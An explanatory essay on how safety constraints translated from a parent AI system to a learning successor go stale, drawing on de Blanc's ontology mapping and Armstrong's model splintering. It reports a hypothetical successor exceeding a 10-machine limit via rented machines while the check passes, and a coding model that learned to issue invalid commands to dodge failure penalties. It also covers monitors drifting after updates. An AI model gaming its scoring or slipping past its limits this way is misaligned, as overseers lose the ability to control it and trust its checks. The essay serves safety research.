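# Keeping a translated safety constraint valid while a successor AI system keeps learning

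## What it means for a translated constraint to go stale

When one AI system builds another, or is replaced by a newer version of itself, someone has to restate the first system's safety limits in terms the second can apply. Suppose a system that runs a company's computing jobs may control at most 10 machines. Its developers replace it with a newer system that has no single notion of "controlling" a machine but does keep track of login credentials, so they restate the limit as "hold the credentials for at most 10 machines". This works at first, because the newer system can use a machine only if it holds the credentials for it. Some months later, the system learns that it can pay an outside supplier to run jobs on the supplier's machines. It now holds credentials for 8 machines and has work of its own choosing running on another 40, but a check of the restated limit counts only the 8 and passes.

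The limit on machines is the *constraint*, a restriction on what a system may do or bring about. The older system, in whose concepts the developers first stated the constraint, is the *parent*. The newer one, which must obey it, is the *successor*, and a successor may be a separate system or the same system after an update. The *handoff* is the moment at which the successor receives the constraint. Each system has a *world model*, meaning whatever it uses to represent and predict its surroundings, and an *ontology*, the set of concepts, or kinds of thing, that the world model works with. "Machine under control" belonged to the parent's ontology. The successor's had "machine" and "credential" instead. A *translation* is a rule that restates the constraint in the successor's ontology, which here is the count of credentials. A *stale translation* is one that fitted at handoff and, after further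 learning, no longer picks out what the constraint was about. (The developers could instead have passed the constraint on as a pointer, an instruction to respect whatever the parent meant by "control", and left the successor to work out what that was.)

This kind of staleness is easy to miss. If the successor had stopped using credentials altogether, the rule would have had nothing to count, and somebody would probably have noticed. But the successor still needs credentials for its 8 machines, so the rule still produces a plausible count.

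### Four failures that look alike

Several faults can leave the successor over its limit while the rule detects no violation, and the repair depends on which fault has occurred.

The translation may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the successor already understood commissioned work at handoff and the developers overlooked it. The credentials rule was then a mistake from the first day, and a careful tester could have found it that day by having the successor list every way it knew to get a computation run. Whether the rule was wrong from the start or went stale depends on the successor's ontology at handoff. If the successor had no concept of commissioning, no rule written in its concepts could have mentioned it, however well the developers understood the cloud computing market.

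A successor can also encounter unfamiliar inputs without having learned anything new. For example, a model that has only seen passwords might fail to recognize a hardware key that unlocks a machine as a credential. Machine learning researchers call this change in inputs distribution shift. The concept "credential" still suits the constraint, but the model is misapplying it. More training examples would help, as would a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person. Translating the constraint again would not help, because the model would still fail to recognize the key.

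To illustrate *encoding drift*, suppose the rule uses a *probe* instead of counting entries in a list. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. The developers fit the probe to the pattern that marks machines whose credentials the successor holds. After they retrain the successor, it distinguishes these machines from others as reliably as before, but the pattern has changed and the probe is still fitted to the old one. The developers can fix this almost mechanically by refitting the probe on the old labelled examples, without reconsidering what control is.

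*Splintering* does force somebody to think about the limit. Before the discovery, "machines I hold credentials for" and "machines I can get work done on" were the same machines. Afterwards they are two separate concepts, and both fit every case recorded at handoff, so refitting on those cases can't determine which one to use. That depends on what the limit was for. If it was meant to cap the computing power at the successor's disposal, the supplier's 40 machines count. If it was meant to keep the successor from altering the software on too many computers, perhaps they don't. The parent never had to settle this and may have had no view.

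Only encoding drift and splintering are forms of staleness caused by learning. Both can occur in the same update, which makes diagnosis difficult. If a developer refits a failed probe and it then classifies every old example correctly, the refit has repaired the drift, but that result doesn't show whether the concept has split.

### How systems go on learning after release

A successor can acquire the idea of commissioned work in at least four ways, which are within a conversation, through stored memory, through periodic retraining, or through changes to its weights (the numerical parameters set during training) while it is in use. As of late 2026, the first three are widely used, while the fourth is still mostly research.

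*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as having an internal state z, which includes the conversation so far, any stored memories and the weights. The system draws its response to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z stays at its release value, so the distribution depends only on x. In a system that learns, z changes, and the same question can get a different answer in June than it did in March. A translation made at handoff fits one value of z and may no longer fit once z changes. The paper excludes new version releases and one-off fine-tuning from its definition of continual learning because a person has to start them, but they should be included here because the constraint has to outlast the release of a new version.

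The most familiar form of learning happens within a conversation. An agent that reads a supplier's price list halfway through a task can act on it until the session ends, when that knowledge is lost. If the learning made the constraint stale, that staleness ends then too, though 40 machines may already have run for a week.

Stored memory removes that time limit. The system writes notes to an external store and reads them back in later sessions, without changing its weights. In June 2026, Gangwar reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI was giving its chatbot a memory that revises its own entries over time, first for paying users in the United States and within weeks for free users. Agent developers can buy something similar. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past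 sessions, extracts patterns and reorganises the stored memory, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share one store, so one agent's discovery about suppliers could reach the others.

Memory alone can substantially change what a system can do. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights kept a record of verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents, and the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Unchanged weights are therefore poor evidence that a translated constraint still fits the system.

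In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez instead separates memory from continual learning proper, because a developer can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Barez is right that memory is easier to repair, and Anthropic's memory product, which logs every change and lets developers return to an earlier version, supports this. But the distinction matters much less to whether the translation still fits. A one-line note that suppliers will run jobs for money is enough to split the concept of control, and the successor may well rediscover this fact after someone deletes the note.

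Most deployed models change their weights through periodic retraining. The developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. The interval between versions used to be months, but it can now be hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on its users' reactions, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) from use of the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. The new version goes live if the tests find no serious regression.

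Cursor also had a problem much like the 10-machine problem. Its training process originally discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure would then not count against it. Until the model learned this, avoiding a penalty had matched doing acceptable work closely enough to train on. The flaw did harm only once the model had changed, though the scoring rule was arguably wrong from the start. The engineers fixed it by rewriting the rule so that invalid commands counted as failures.

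Larger companies now sell repeated retraining as a service. Dotson reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (2026) that Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data, and that each improved version becomes the baseline for the next. This is a natural way to raise quality, but if developers compare each version only with the one before, a translated constraint can lose a little accuracy at every step without any single comparison looking bad.

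Changing the weights during use would remove the pause between versions. Barez wrote in January 2026 that this had not arrived at scale for the most capable models and was probably some way off. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from late October, still describes language models as "largely static" once deployed, and proposes a separate "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new knowledge. The evidence that changing weights during use would help much is not yet strong. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. With no learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Letting it see its past attempts raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement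 learning raised it to 51.6%. These results suggest that for now an agent learns most of what it learns about its surroundings through context and memory, which are already widely used, though the study tested one small model and the balance may differ for larger models or longer deployments.

The need for certification also limits learning in deployment. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such learning, because the benchmark report, the review by testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and any outside approval all refer to one specific set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights while the file its developers shipped stays the same. If that works, an inspector who checks only that the file is unaltered will find nothing wrong, even if the model has learned a great deal.

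### Why tests made at release describe a fixed object

Barez describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests a model M and writes a report, and the developer releases M. The report applies to the model people use because it is the same model the institute tested. If the weights change during use, people are using M′ and then M″, and the report gradually stops describing the model they have.

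This can happen without an attack. Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some are security researchers with good reason to discuss software flaws, and learning from them makes the assistant better at exploiting flaws. Others push back when it refuses a request, and because most of these users turn out to be legitimate, it learns to refuse less. Testing the assistant constantly to catch such changes would make the tests part of what it learns from, and it may get better at passing them without getting safer.

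Monitors have the same weakness as one-off tests because developers calibrate them on the version of the model they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After the model learns more, the monitor may raise alarms over things the model now handles correctly, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist when developers calibrated it. The methods that make models safe in the first place are also vulnerable to further learning. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote for a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, the researcher Stephanie Chan points out that many alignment techniques, including training on human or AI feedback, assume a single static base model.

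These claims are arguments more than findings. Pacchiardi and colleagues support theirs mainly with examples of side effects from ordinary, one-off training. In one case, a developer rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style, and the resulting model kept bringing up goblins. Such cases show that training for one trait can shift an unrelated one. How often a monitor or a translated constraint fails after an update still has to be measured.

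Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to run a full test after every step of learning for systems that adapt separately to each user. They propose testing how a system changes over time. Evaluators would put copies of it through long stretches of simulated work, pause the learning at intervals, and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They would then train a monitor on the results to forecast how a deployed copy will change. To test the 10-machine limit this way, evaluators would run many copies of the successor through months of simulated business and check periodically whether any had got work done on a machine without holding that machine's credentials. The share of copies that had, and how soon they did it, would give a rough idea of how long the translation is likely to stay valid.

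Pacchiardi and colleagues use ideas from the study of dynamical systems to describe the proposal's limits. Two copies that start out almost identical may diverge widely, as weather forecasts do. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated runs may never enter the one that matters. Finally, a single run in which the successor discovers suppliers is enough to show that this can happen, but even a thousand runs without the discovery cannot rule it out.

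Barez suggests, among other measures, limiting how far a deployed model may move from the version that passed its tests and automatically re-testing it if it exceeds that limit. This might catch much of the encoding drift. Splintering is harder to catch this way because distance from the tested version is a poor indicator of it. For example, the discovery that undid the credentials rule could be one sentence in a memory file, with no change to the weights.

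Somebody will have to renew the translation at some point, but it is hard to decide when to do it, who should do it, and how to check the result. Renewing it at every update would mean four or five times a day for a model on Cursor's schedule, and each renewal could introduce an error. The successor is best placed to translate into its new concepts, but it is also the system that the constraint is meant to restrain, while the parent may have no concept of a supplier. To check a new translation, the developers can store *reference cases* at handoff, which are labelled examples of what the constraint permits and forbids, and test each new version of the rule on them. But every machine in those examples is one that the successor either held credentials for or could not use at all, so a rule that ignores the 40 rented machines will pass.

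## Making the translation at handoff

To hand the 10-machine limit to a successor, someone first has to find what in the successor's world model corresponds to a machine under control. Researchers call the general task the *ontology identification problem*. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), describes it as connecting a system's goals to its world model so that a change in the model does not change what the goals bring about. The literature is mostly about goals, but a constraint raises the same problem because it also has to refer to something in the model.

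### The diamond example

The usual example is a system built to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a site Eliezer Yudkowsky started for writing about AI safety, uses diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their system represents each atom as a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal is then a short program that counts the type-6 records whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 records.

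Now the system learns nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 records, so the program counts zero diamonds even though the world has as many as before. A chemist would repair the definition by reading "carbon atom" as "atom whose nucleus has six protons". Arbital calls this repair utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem with no candidate formula.

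The chemist's repair also decides whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, a question the programmers never considered. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, so it weighs more, but it forms the same chemical bonds. It is carbon if the definition is "six protons", but not if the definition is "six protons and six neutrons". No experiment will show which definition the programmers meant, since they had never heard of neutrons. This is an example of splintering in which little depends on the answer.

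The programmers might also know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the system's internal representation. According to Arbital, this will probably happen first, because a system is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. One remedy is to write a program that searches the model for things with the right parts in the right arrangement, instead of relying on a label, and to run it again whenever the representation changes.

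A commenter on the article objects that the whole difficulty comes from writing the goal by hand in a particular ontology. If a system learned from experience what a "programmer" is, the same learning process could identify programmers again under a new theory of physics. This answers encoding drift well, but it doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

### De Blanc's procedure

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a procedure, for a much simpler kind of world, for translating a goal from one model to another. Pärnpuu credits the paper with first defining the problem.

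The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed number n of hidden states that the system cannot observe directly. At each time step, the system takes an action, the model moves to a state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Two kinds of matrices specify the model completely. For each action x, an n × n transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

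O₀ is the old model and O₁ is the new one, and their matrices have the same subscripts. De Blanc considers a single agent that replaces its own model, but O₀ can also be the parent's model and O₁ the successor's, provided both use the same actions and sensor readings. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of O₀ but is not defined on the states of O₁.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. The system evaluates a new state by translating it into old terms with φ and then applying U, so U∘φ is a utility function on the new states. The map is stochastic, so it can send one new state to several old states, each with some probability. In that case, U∘φ is the average of U over those old states, weighted by the probabilities.

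Any φ would produce some utility function, so the difficulty is choosing a good one. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical apart from the names, φ should come close to matching each state with its counterpart. To achieve this, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. The second map is written φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

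Suppose the system is in some state of the new model and takes action x. The new model predicts the next state directly, through T₁ˣ. We can also predict it by translating the state into old terms with φ, applying the old model's T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible for every state and action. Similarly, translating an old state into new terms, applying T₁ˣ, and translating the result back should match the prediction of T₀ˣ as closely as possible. The sensor readings expected in a new state should also match those expected in the old states it translates to.

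De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). Here P is the true probability distribution over outcomes i, and Q is an approximation to it. The divergence is the extra surprise, on average, for somebody who expects Q when outcomes really follow P. It is zero only when the two are identical, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen under P. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between corresponding columns. De Blanc treats each model's own matrix as the truth and the route through the other model as the approximation, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

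Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, which the matrix sizes don't allow. The paper's text describes the version above.) The hill-climbing search starts from random maps, makes small changes, keeps those that lower the total, and stops when no small change helps.

### A corridor with an extra location

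De Blanc tests the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor has three readings, for the left end, the right end and anywhere between them. The goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 at location 4 and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

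No perfect translation exists here. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that a map can reduce a world model to a smaller model with the same predictions only if the states it merges are interchangeable. They must give the same sensor readings with the same probabilities, and lead to each merged group of states with the same probabilities. In the five-location corridor, only the three middle locations give the same reading. Of these, only location 2 is one step from the left end, and only location 4 is one step from the right end. Merging any two of them would make some predictions wrong, so the procedure has to approximate.

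De Blanc ran the search 10 times and kept the best result. Each row below shows where φ sends one location of the new corridor.

| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end locations match, and the new middle location is about half old location 2 and half old location 3. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ also matches the end locations. It sends old location 2 to new location 2 with probability 0.715 and to the new middle location with probability 0.270. It sends old location 3 to new location 4 with probability 0.715 and to the new middle location with probability 0.283.

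One term in the total comes from stepping left at the right end of the new corridor, location 5. The new model predicts location 4 with certainty. On the roundabout route, new location 5 maps to old location 4, a step left leads to old location 3, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new location 4 with probability 0.715. The divergence is log₂(1/0.715), or about half a bit. Another step left, from new location 4, should lead to the middle, but the roundabout route gives the middle a probability of only 0.270, so the divergence is about 1.9 bits. The old corridor is one step too short to reproduce every move in the new one, so some error has to remain, and this map leaves it among the middle locations.

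The sensor terms keep the ends aligned. A map that sent new location 4 to old location 4 with certainty would predict the right-end reading where the new model predicts the middle reading, so the divergence would be infinite.

De Blanc also checks how much information survives translation into the new model and back. The matrix product φφ⁻¹ shows where each old location ends up after this round trip.

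| Starting at | Back at old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0.014 | 0.851 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.856 | 0.001 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The paper prints 0.137 where this table has 0.001 in the row for old location 3, but that row would then add up to more than 1.) A round trip from either end location always returns to it, and one from either middle location returns about 85% of the time. De Blanc also describes the reverse trip, from new to old and back, as close to perfect, but this overstates the result. Its diagonal is 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1, so a trip that starts at the new middle location returns there only 28% of the time and ends at each neighbour more often than that. Even a perfect round trip would not prove that the map is right.

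The translation preserves the goal. U∘φ is 1 at new location 5 and 0 at the other four, so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

### Carrying a constraint with the same map

Suppose the programmers had instead given the agent a constraint, "never stand at the right end". Let C be 1 in forbidden states and 0 in permitted ones, so that C is 1 only at old location 4. C∘φ then forbids new location 5 and permits the rest. The procedure stays the same because φ depends only on the two models. Once the developers have φ, they can use it for any goal or constraint written in the old model.

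Goals and constraints differ where the map is uncertain. The constraint "never stand at old location 3", for example, translates to 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0 across the five new locations. An agent with a goal can weigh a value of 0.496 against the alternatives, but a constraint must either permit the middle location or forbid it, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, this constraint permits the middle location, while "never stand at old location 2", with a value of 0.503, forbids it. The corridor is symmetrical, so that difference is an accident of the search. A cut-off of 0.1 would forbid the middle location in both cases, but it would add some unnecessary caution. De Blanc's procedure doesn't need a cut-off for goals, and it doesn't supply one for constraints.

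De Blanc also allows a second reading of the goal, in which, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected. This reading can be the correct one for a constraint. For example, the programmers might have put old location 4 off limits because of a trapdoor three steps from the left wall. The trapdoor would then be at new location 4, where C∘φ lets the agent stand. Neither model includes the trapdoor, so a better search would return the same answer. Only a record of why the programmers wanted the constraint would reveal the mistake.

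### Translating before the system is switched on

De Blanc expected the programmers to run this search before they switched the agent on, rather than have the agent run it each time it learned something. They would describe a family of ontologies with a few parameters, write the utility function for one of them, and have the procedure translate it to all the others. For the corridor, the family might be every length from 2 to 1,000 locations, so an agent that found itself in a corridor of 700 locations would already have the translation.

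This assumes that every model the agent will ever adopt belongs to the family. A corridor with a side door doesn't, nor does one whose ends join in a loop. If the world turns out to be outside the family, the system may not halt. Arbital describes a diamond maker with unlimited computing power that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest hypothesis still open to it is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera shows. The program that counts type-6 records still works perfectly, but the diamond maker now tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody can say what that would look like to us.

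That is a thought experiment about a system nobody could build. A successor that learns its concepts from data would more likely adopt a model for which it has no translation. Its developers could not list the family in advance, because they don't know what concepts it will form. They might not have to for some concepts, since *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept can be recovered from any of a broad class of models that make the same predictions.

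### Limits of the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. The corridor map has 20 entries, but a map between two models with a million states each would have a trillion, and the search would have to adjust all of them. The search also found several local optima, maps that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Two teams that ran the search on the same pair of models could therefore hand over different translations of the same constraint.

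The requirement that both models have the same actions and sensor readings is a problem for handoffs, because a successor often has tools that its parent lacked. De Blanc leaves open how to handle replaced sensors and actions, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models.

In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one early reader called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" while so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why the Kullback-Leibler divergence was the right measure, given that D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. The paper doesn't justify the choice. In the corridor example, the measure works well for the ends, which have their own sensor readings, but leaves the middle vague. Control over a machine has no sensor reading of its own, so a translation of the 10-machine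 limit would depend mostly on the transition terms.

For neural networks, researchers now use a map of the same form that is much easier to compute. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how to move a probe from language model A to language model B. The method runs neutral text, with no labels for the concept the probe detects, through both models and fits a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts A's activations from B's. To score an input to B, the method maps B's activations into A's space and applies A's probe there, so the probe corresponds to U and the fitted map to φ. If M is the matrix of that map and w is the vector of the probe's weights, the transferred probe has weights Mᵀw, and the constant only shifts the score.

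*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that transferred probes beat chance on most datasets without retraining. That makes the approach practical, but beating chance is a low bar for a safety limit. The linear map also matches only what the two models compute on the same text. De Blanc's stricter requirement was that the models agree about what happens after each action, which is more relevant to a constraint on what a system may do.

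### What to store at handoff

Renewing the translation requires fitting a new map to a later version of the successor's model, which is possible only if everything needed for the fit is still available. The following list is inferred from how the procedure works and is not an established standard.

- The original constraint, in the parent's terms. U∘φ needs U. A team that kept only the credentials rule would be translating a translation, with any mistakes already in it.
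- The parent's world model, in a form that still runs. Every term in de Blanc's total compares the old model with the new one, so without the old one there is nothing to fit the new map to. For a neural network this means the weights and the software to run them.
- The maps in both directions, along with the divergence that remained and the exact version of the successor they were fitted to. A later team can then see what has moved, and which entries were uncertain from the start.
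- The reference cases. The search uses no labelled examples, so these provide a separate check on its result.
- The intended purpose, in plain language, for cases like the trapdoor.
- The tolerated error rates, with one figure for permitting what the constraint should forbid and another for forbidding what it should permit. The cut-off follows from these.

Biologists face a simpler version of this problem when they link the terms of one medical vocabulary to those of another, because the vocabularies keep changing. Many such links used to circulate as two-column tables with no record of who had made them or how exact they were. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format that can record, for each link, the versions of both vocabularies, the author or tool that produced it, and a level of confidence. The format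 can also record rejected links, so that later users can tell them from links nobody considered. Developers could likewise record the readings of "control" that they rejected.

Keeping the old model also has a parallel in vocabulary mapping. *Context-based refinement of mappings in evolving life science ontologies* (Yamamoto, Destro and dos Reis, 2023) presents techniques for updating links after a new release without matching the whole vocabulary again, and these techniques require multiple versions of the vocabularies. The SSSOM format leaves the purpose of a link implicit, on the assumption that a correct link is correct in every context, but a safety constraint can't rely on that assumption.

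Suppose the developers of the 10-machine system had stored everything on the list. Once the successor's model included suppliers, they would fit a new φ from that model to the parent's. A rented machine behaves like a machine under control when the successor sends it a job, but not when it tries to change the machine's software. The new map would therefore probably divide the rented machine between two of the parent's states, much as de Blanc's map divides the middle of the corridor. The developers would see a value well away from both 0 and 1, and could look up the limit's purpose before deciding whether the 40 machines count.

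## Which later discoveries break a translation

Most of what a successor learns after handoff does not affect a translated constraint. It may learn that jobs run faster at night, or that the company has opened a second data centre, and the credentials rule still counts the right machines. The discovery of suppliers was different because it separated two things that had always gone together. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to describe exactly what happens to a concept in such cases. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask which concepts any later model must contain.

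### Armstrong's account of splintering

Armstrong calls the breakdown *model splintering*, and gives temperature as an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). People once used a single concept for how hot a day was and how hot it felt. That concept has since split into a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the sensation that neuroscientists study. An old instruction to keep a sickroom at a moderate temperature could refer to the thermometer reading or to the patient's comfort. Energy was easier to translate, at least until general relativity, because only one new concept was a serious candidate to replace the old one. Armstrong adds that physics may make translation look easier than it is, since physicists may have discarded other candidates along the way.

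*Technical model refinement formalism*, a note from 2020, formalizes the idea. A model M = (F, E, Q) has three parts. F is the set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or whether the successor controls machine 7. E is the set of environments the model covers, where each environment is one combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution that gives the model's predictions. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in the set E₁ given that it is in the set E₂. In the ideal gas laws, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and Q gives any one of them from the other three.

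A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a *refinement* of M if it covers everything M covered and predicts at least as well there. Armstrong compares the two using a map q from environments in the new model to the corresponding environments in the old one. Every old environment needs at least one new counterpart and may have several. For example, the van der Waals equation distinguishes between gases, so "a litre of gas at room temperature" becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and q maps them all back to the original environment. In de Blanc's procedure, φ plays the same role but covers every new state, whereas q covers only a subset of the new environments, E*₀, because the old model may have nothing that corresponds to the rest.

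Suppose R is a reward defined on the old environments. A *refactoring* of R is a reward R* on the new environments that agrees with R wherever the two models overlap:

R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E*₀

(The note states this condition for all of E*, but q has no value outside E*₀.) The definition also applies to a constraint, or to the function that is 1 where the successor controls a machine and 0 where it doesn't. A refactoring can take any values outside E*₀. For example, it could count a rented machine as controlled only if its serial number is prime. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, which are simple to state in the new model's features. The refinement *splinters* R if R has no unique natural refactoring. Usually this means that several exist and disagree, but R would also be splintered if it had none.

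The weak point is the word "natural", because how simple a rule is depends on the features available. A rule that is short in a model with the feature "temperature" may be long in one with the feature "difference from normal temperature". Armstrong doesn't offer a measure of simplicity that avoids this dependence.

### Discoveries that leave a concept intact

Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show that adding features to a model need not splinter the reward. A factory handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, and "bleggs", which are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark. The old model has only colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. The new model adds shape and glow, so the reward could now be the number of red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow, or a weighted average of these four counts. On a tray of 60 rubes and 40 bleggs,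 every version gives 60. The reward has not splintered as long as the model gives zero probability to anything except ordinary rubes and bleggs, because all the versions then give the same result in every situation that can happen.

Adding one furred red cube to a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs makes the numbers of red objects and smooth objects differ by one. Strictly speaking, the two refactorings then disagree, but nobody would rewrite the reward over a difference that small. Armstrong's definition therefore has to allow some tolerance, which makes splintering a matter of degree.

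The contents of the objects could cause more trouble. Suppose every cube in the training set contained palladium, but many cubes elsewhere contain vanadium. If the factory sorts the objects to extract palladium, its concept of a rube fails because of a feature that neither the supervisor nor the system had examined.

The 2020 note lists several kinds of refinement. The table sets most of them beside an invented counterpart for the 10-machine limit.

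| What changes in the model | Example in the note | Counterpart for the limit | Credentials rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions from the same features | Using the sine of an angle, not the angle, to predict refraction | Better forecasts of how long jobs take | Still fits |
| Same features, more environments | Extending Newton's mechanics from the Earth to the solar system | A second data centre with the same login system | Still fits |
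| A new feature independent of the old ones | Adding mild rotation to a model of planets that don't collide | The colour of each machine's casing | Still fits |
| A new feature that makes the old ones more precise | Moving from the ideal gas laws to the van der Waals equation | Differences in speed between machines | Counts the right machines, though 10 fast ones do more work |
| Features that used to coincide come apart | Smiling and being happy | Paid work on a supplier's machines | Breaks |

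Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to an entirely new ontology. This suits the mathematics, but it groups distribution shift with splintering, and the two need different precautions. Developers can guard against distribution shift by monitoring the successor's inputs, but to guard against splintering they would have to monitor what it learns.

A concept can also split some time before the split does any harm. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a system that gets a reward of 1 when a customer clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" and 0 when the customer clicks that they are disappointed. When the system starts to track whether customers arrive in a good mood, its predictions improve and the reward stays as clear as before. It then starts to track smiles, which match the clicks almost perfectly in its training data. The reward could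 now be for smiles or for clicks, but this hardly matters while anything that increases one increases the other. The reward splinters only when the system encounters smiling customers who leave without filling in the survey, or bored ones who click at random. For a constraint, this delay would give the developers a chance to repair the translation before it fails.

The same essay proposes a measure of how far a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from R on the labelled data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the most r that the system could expect to obtain by aiming at r alone. The measure is

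Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r)

which is what the system loses by serving the weighted mixture instead of each candidate separately. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of ½ and a maximum of 1. If one policy can secure all of both, the loss is 1 − 1 = 0. If the best the system can do is to secure all of one and a fifth of the other, the mixture is worth 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. A constraint gives the system nothing to maximise, so this formula doesn't apply directly, but developers can compare the answers that rival translations give.

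### The 10-machine limit in numbers

Some weeks after the successor discovers suppliers, it has let some of its rentals lapse and directs the work on 30 machines whose credentials it doesn't hold. It also holds credentials for two machines it no longer uses.

| Holds the credentials | Directs the work | Machines at handoff | Machines now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 30 |
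| Yes | No | 0 | 2 |

At handoff, the successor held a machine's credentials exactly when it directed the work there. The map q therefore takes "both" to "under control" and "neither" to "not under control", and is undefined when the successor holds the credentials without directing the work or directs the work without holding them. Each of those two cases can count as control or not, so four yes-or-no rules fit every case from before the discovery.

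| Rule for "under control" | Count at handoff | Count now | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the credentials and directs the work | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Holds the credentials | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Directs the work | 8 | 38 | No |
| Holds the credentials or directs the work | 8 | 40 | No |

All four rules are short and easy to state, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. The credentials rule gives a count of 10, which is just within the limit, while the rule about directing work gives 38. Combining the two doesn't help much, because with weight α on credentials and 1 − α on directing work, the count is 38 − 28α, which is above 10 for any α less than 1.

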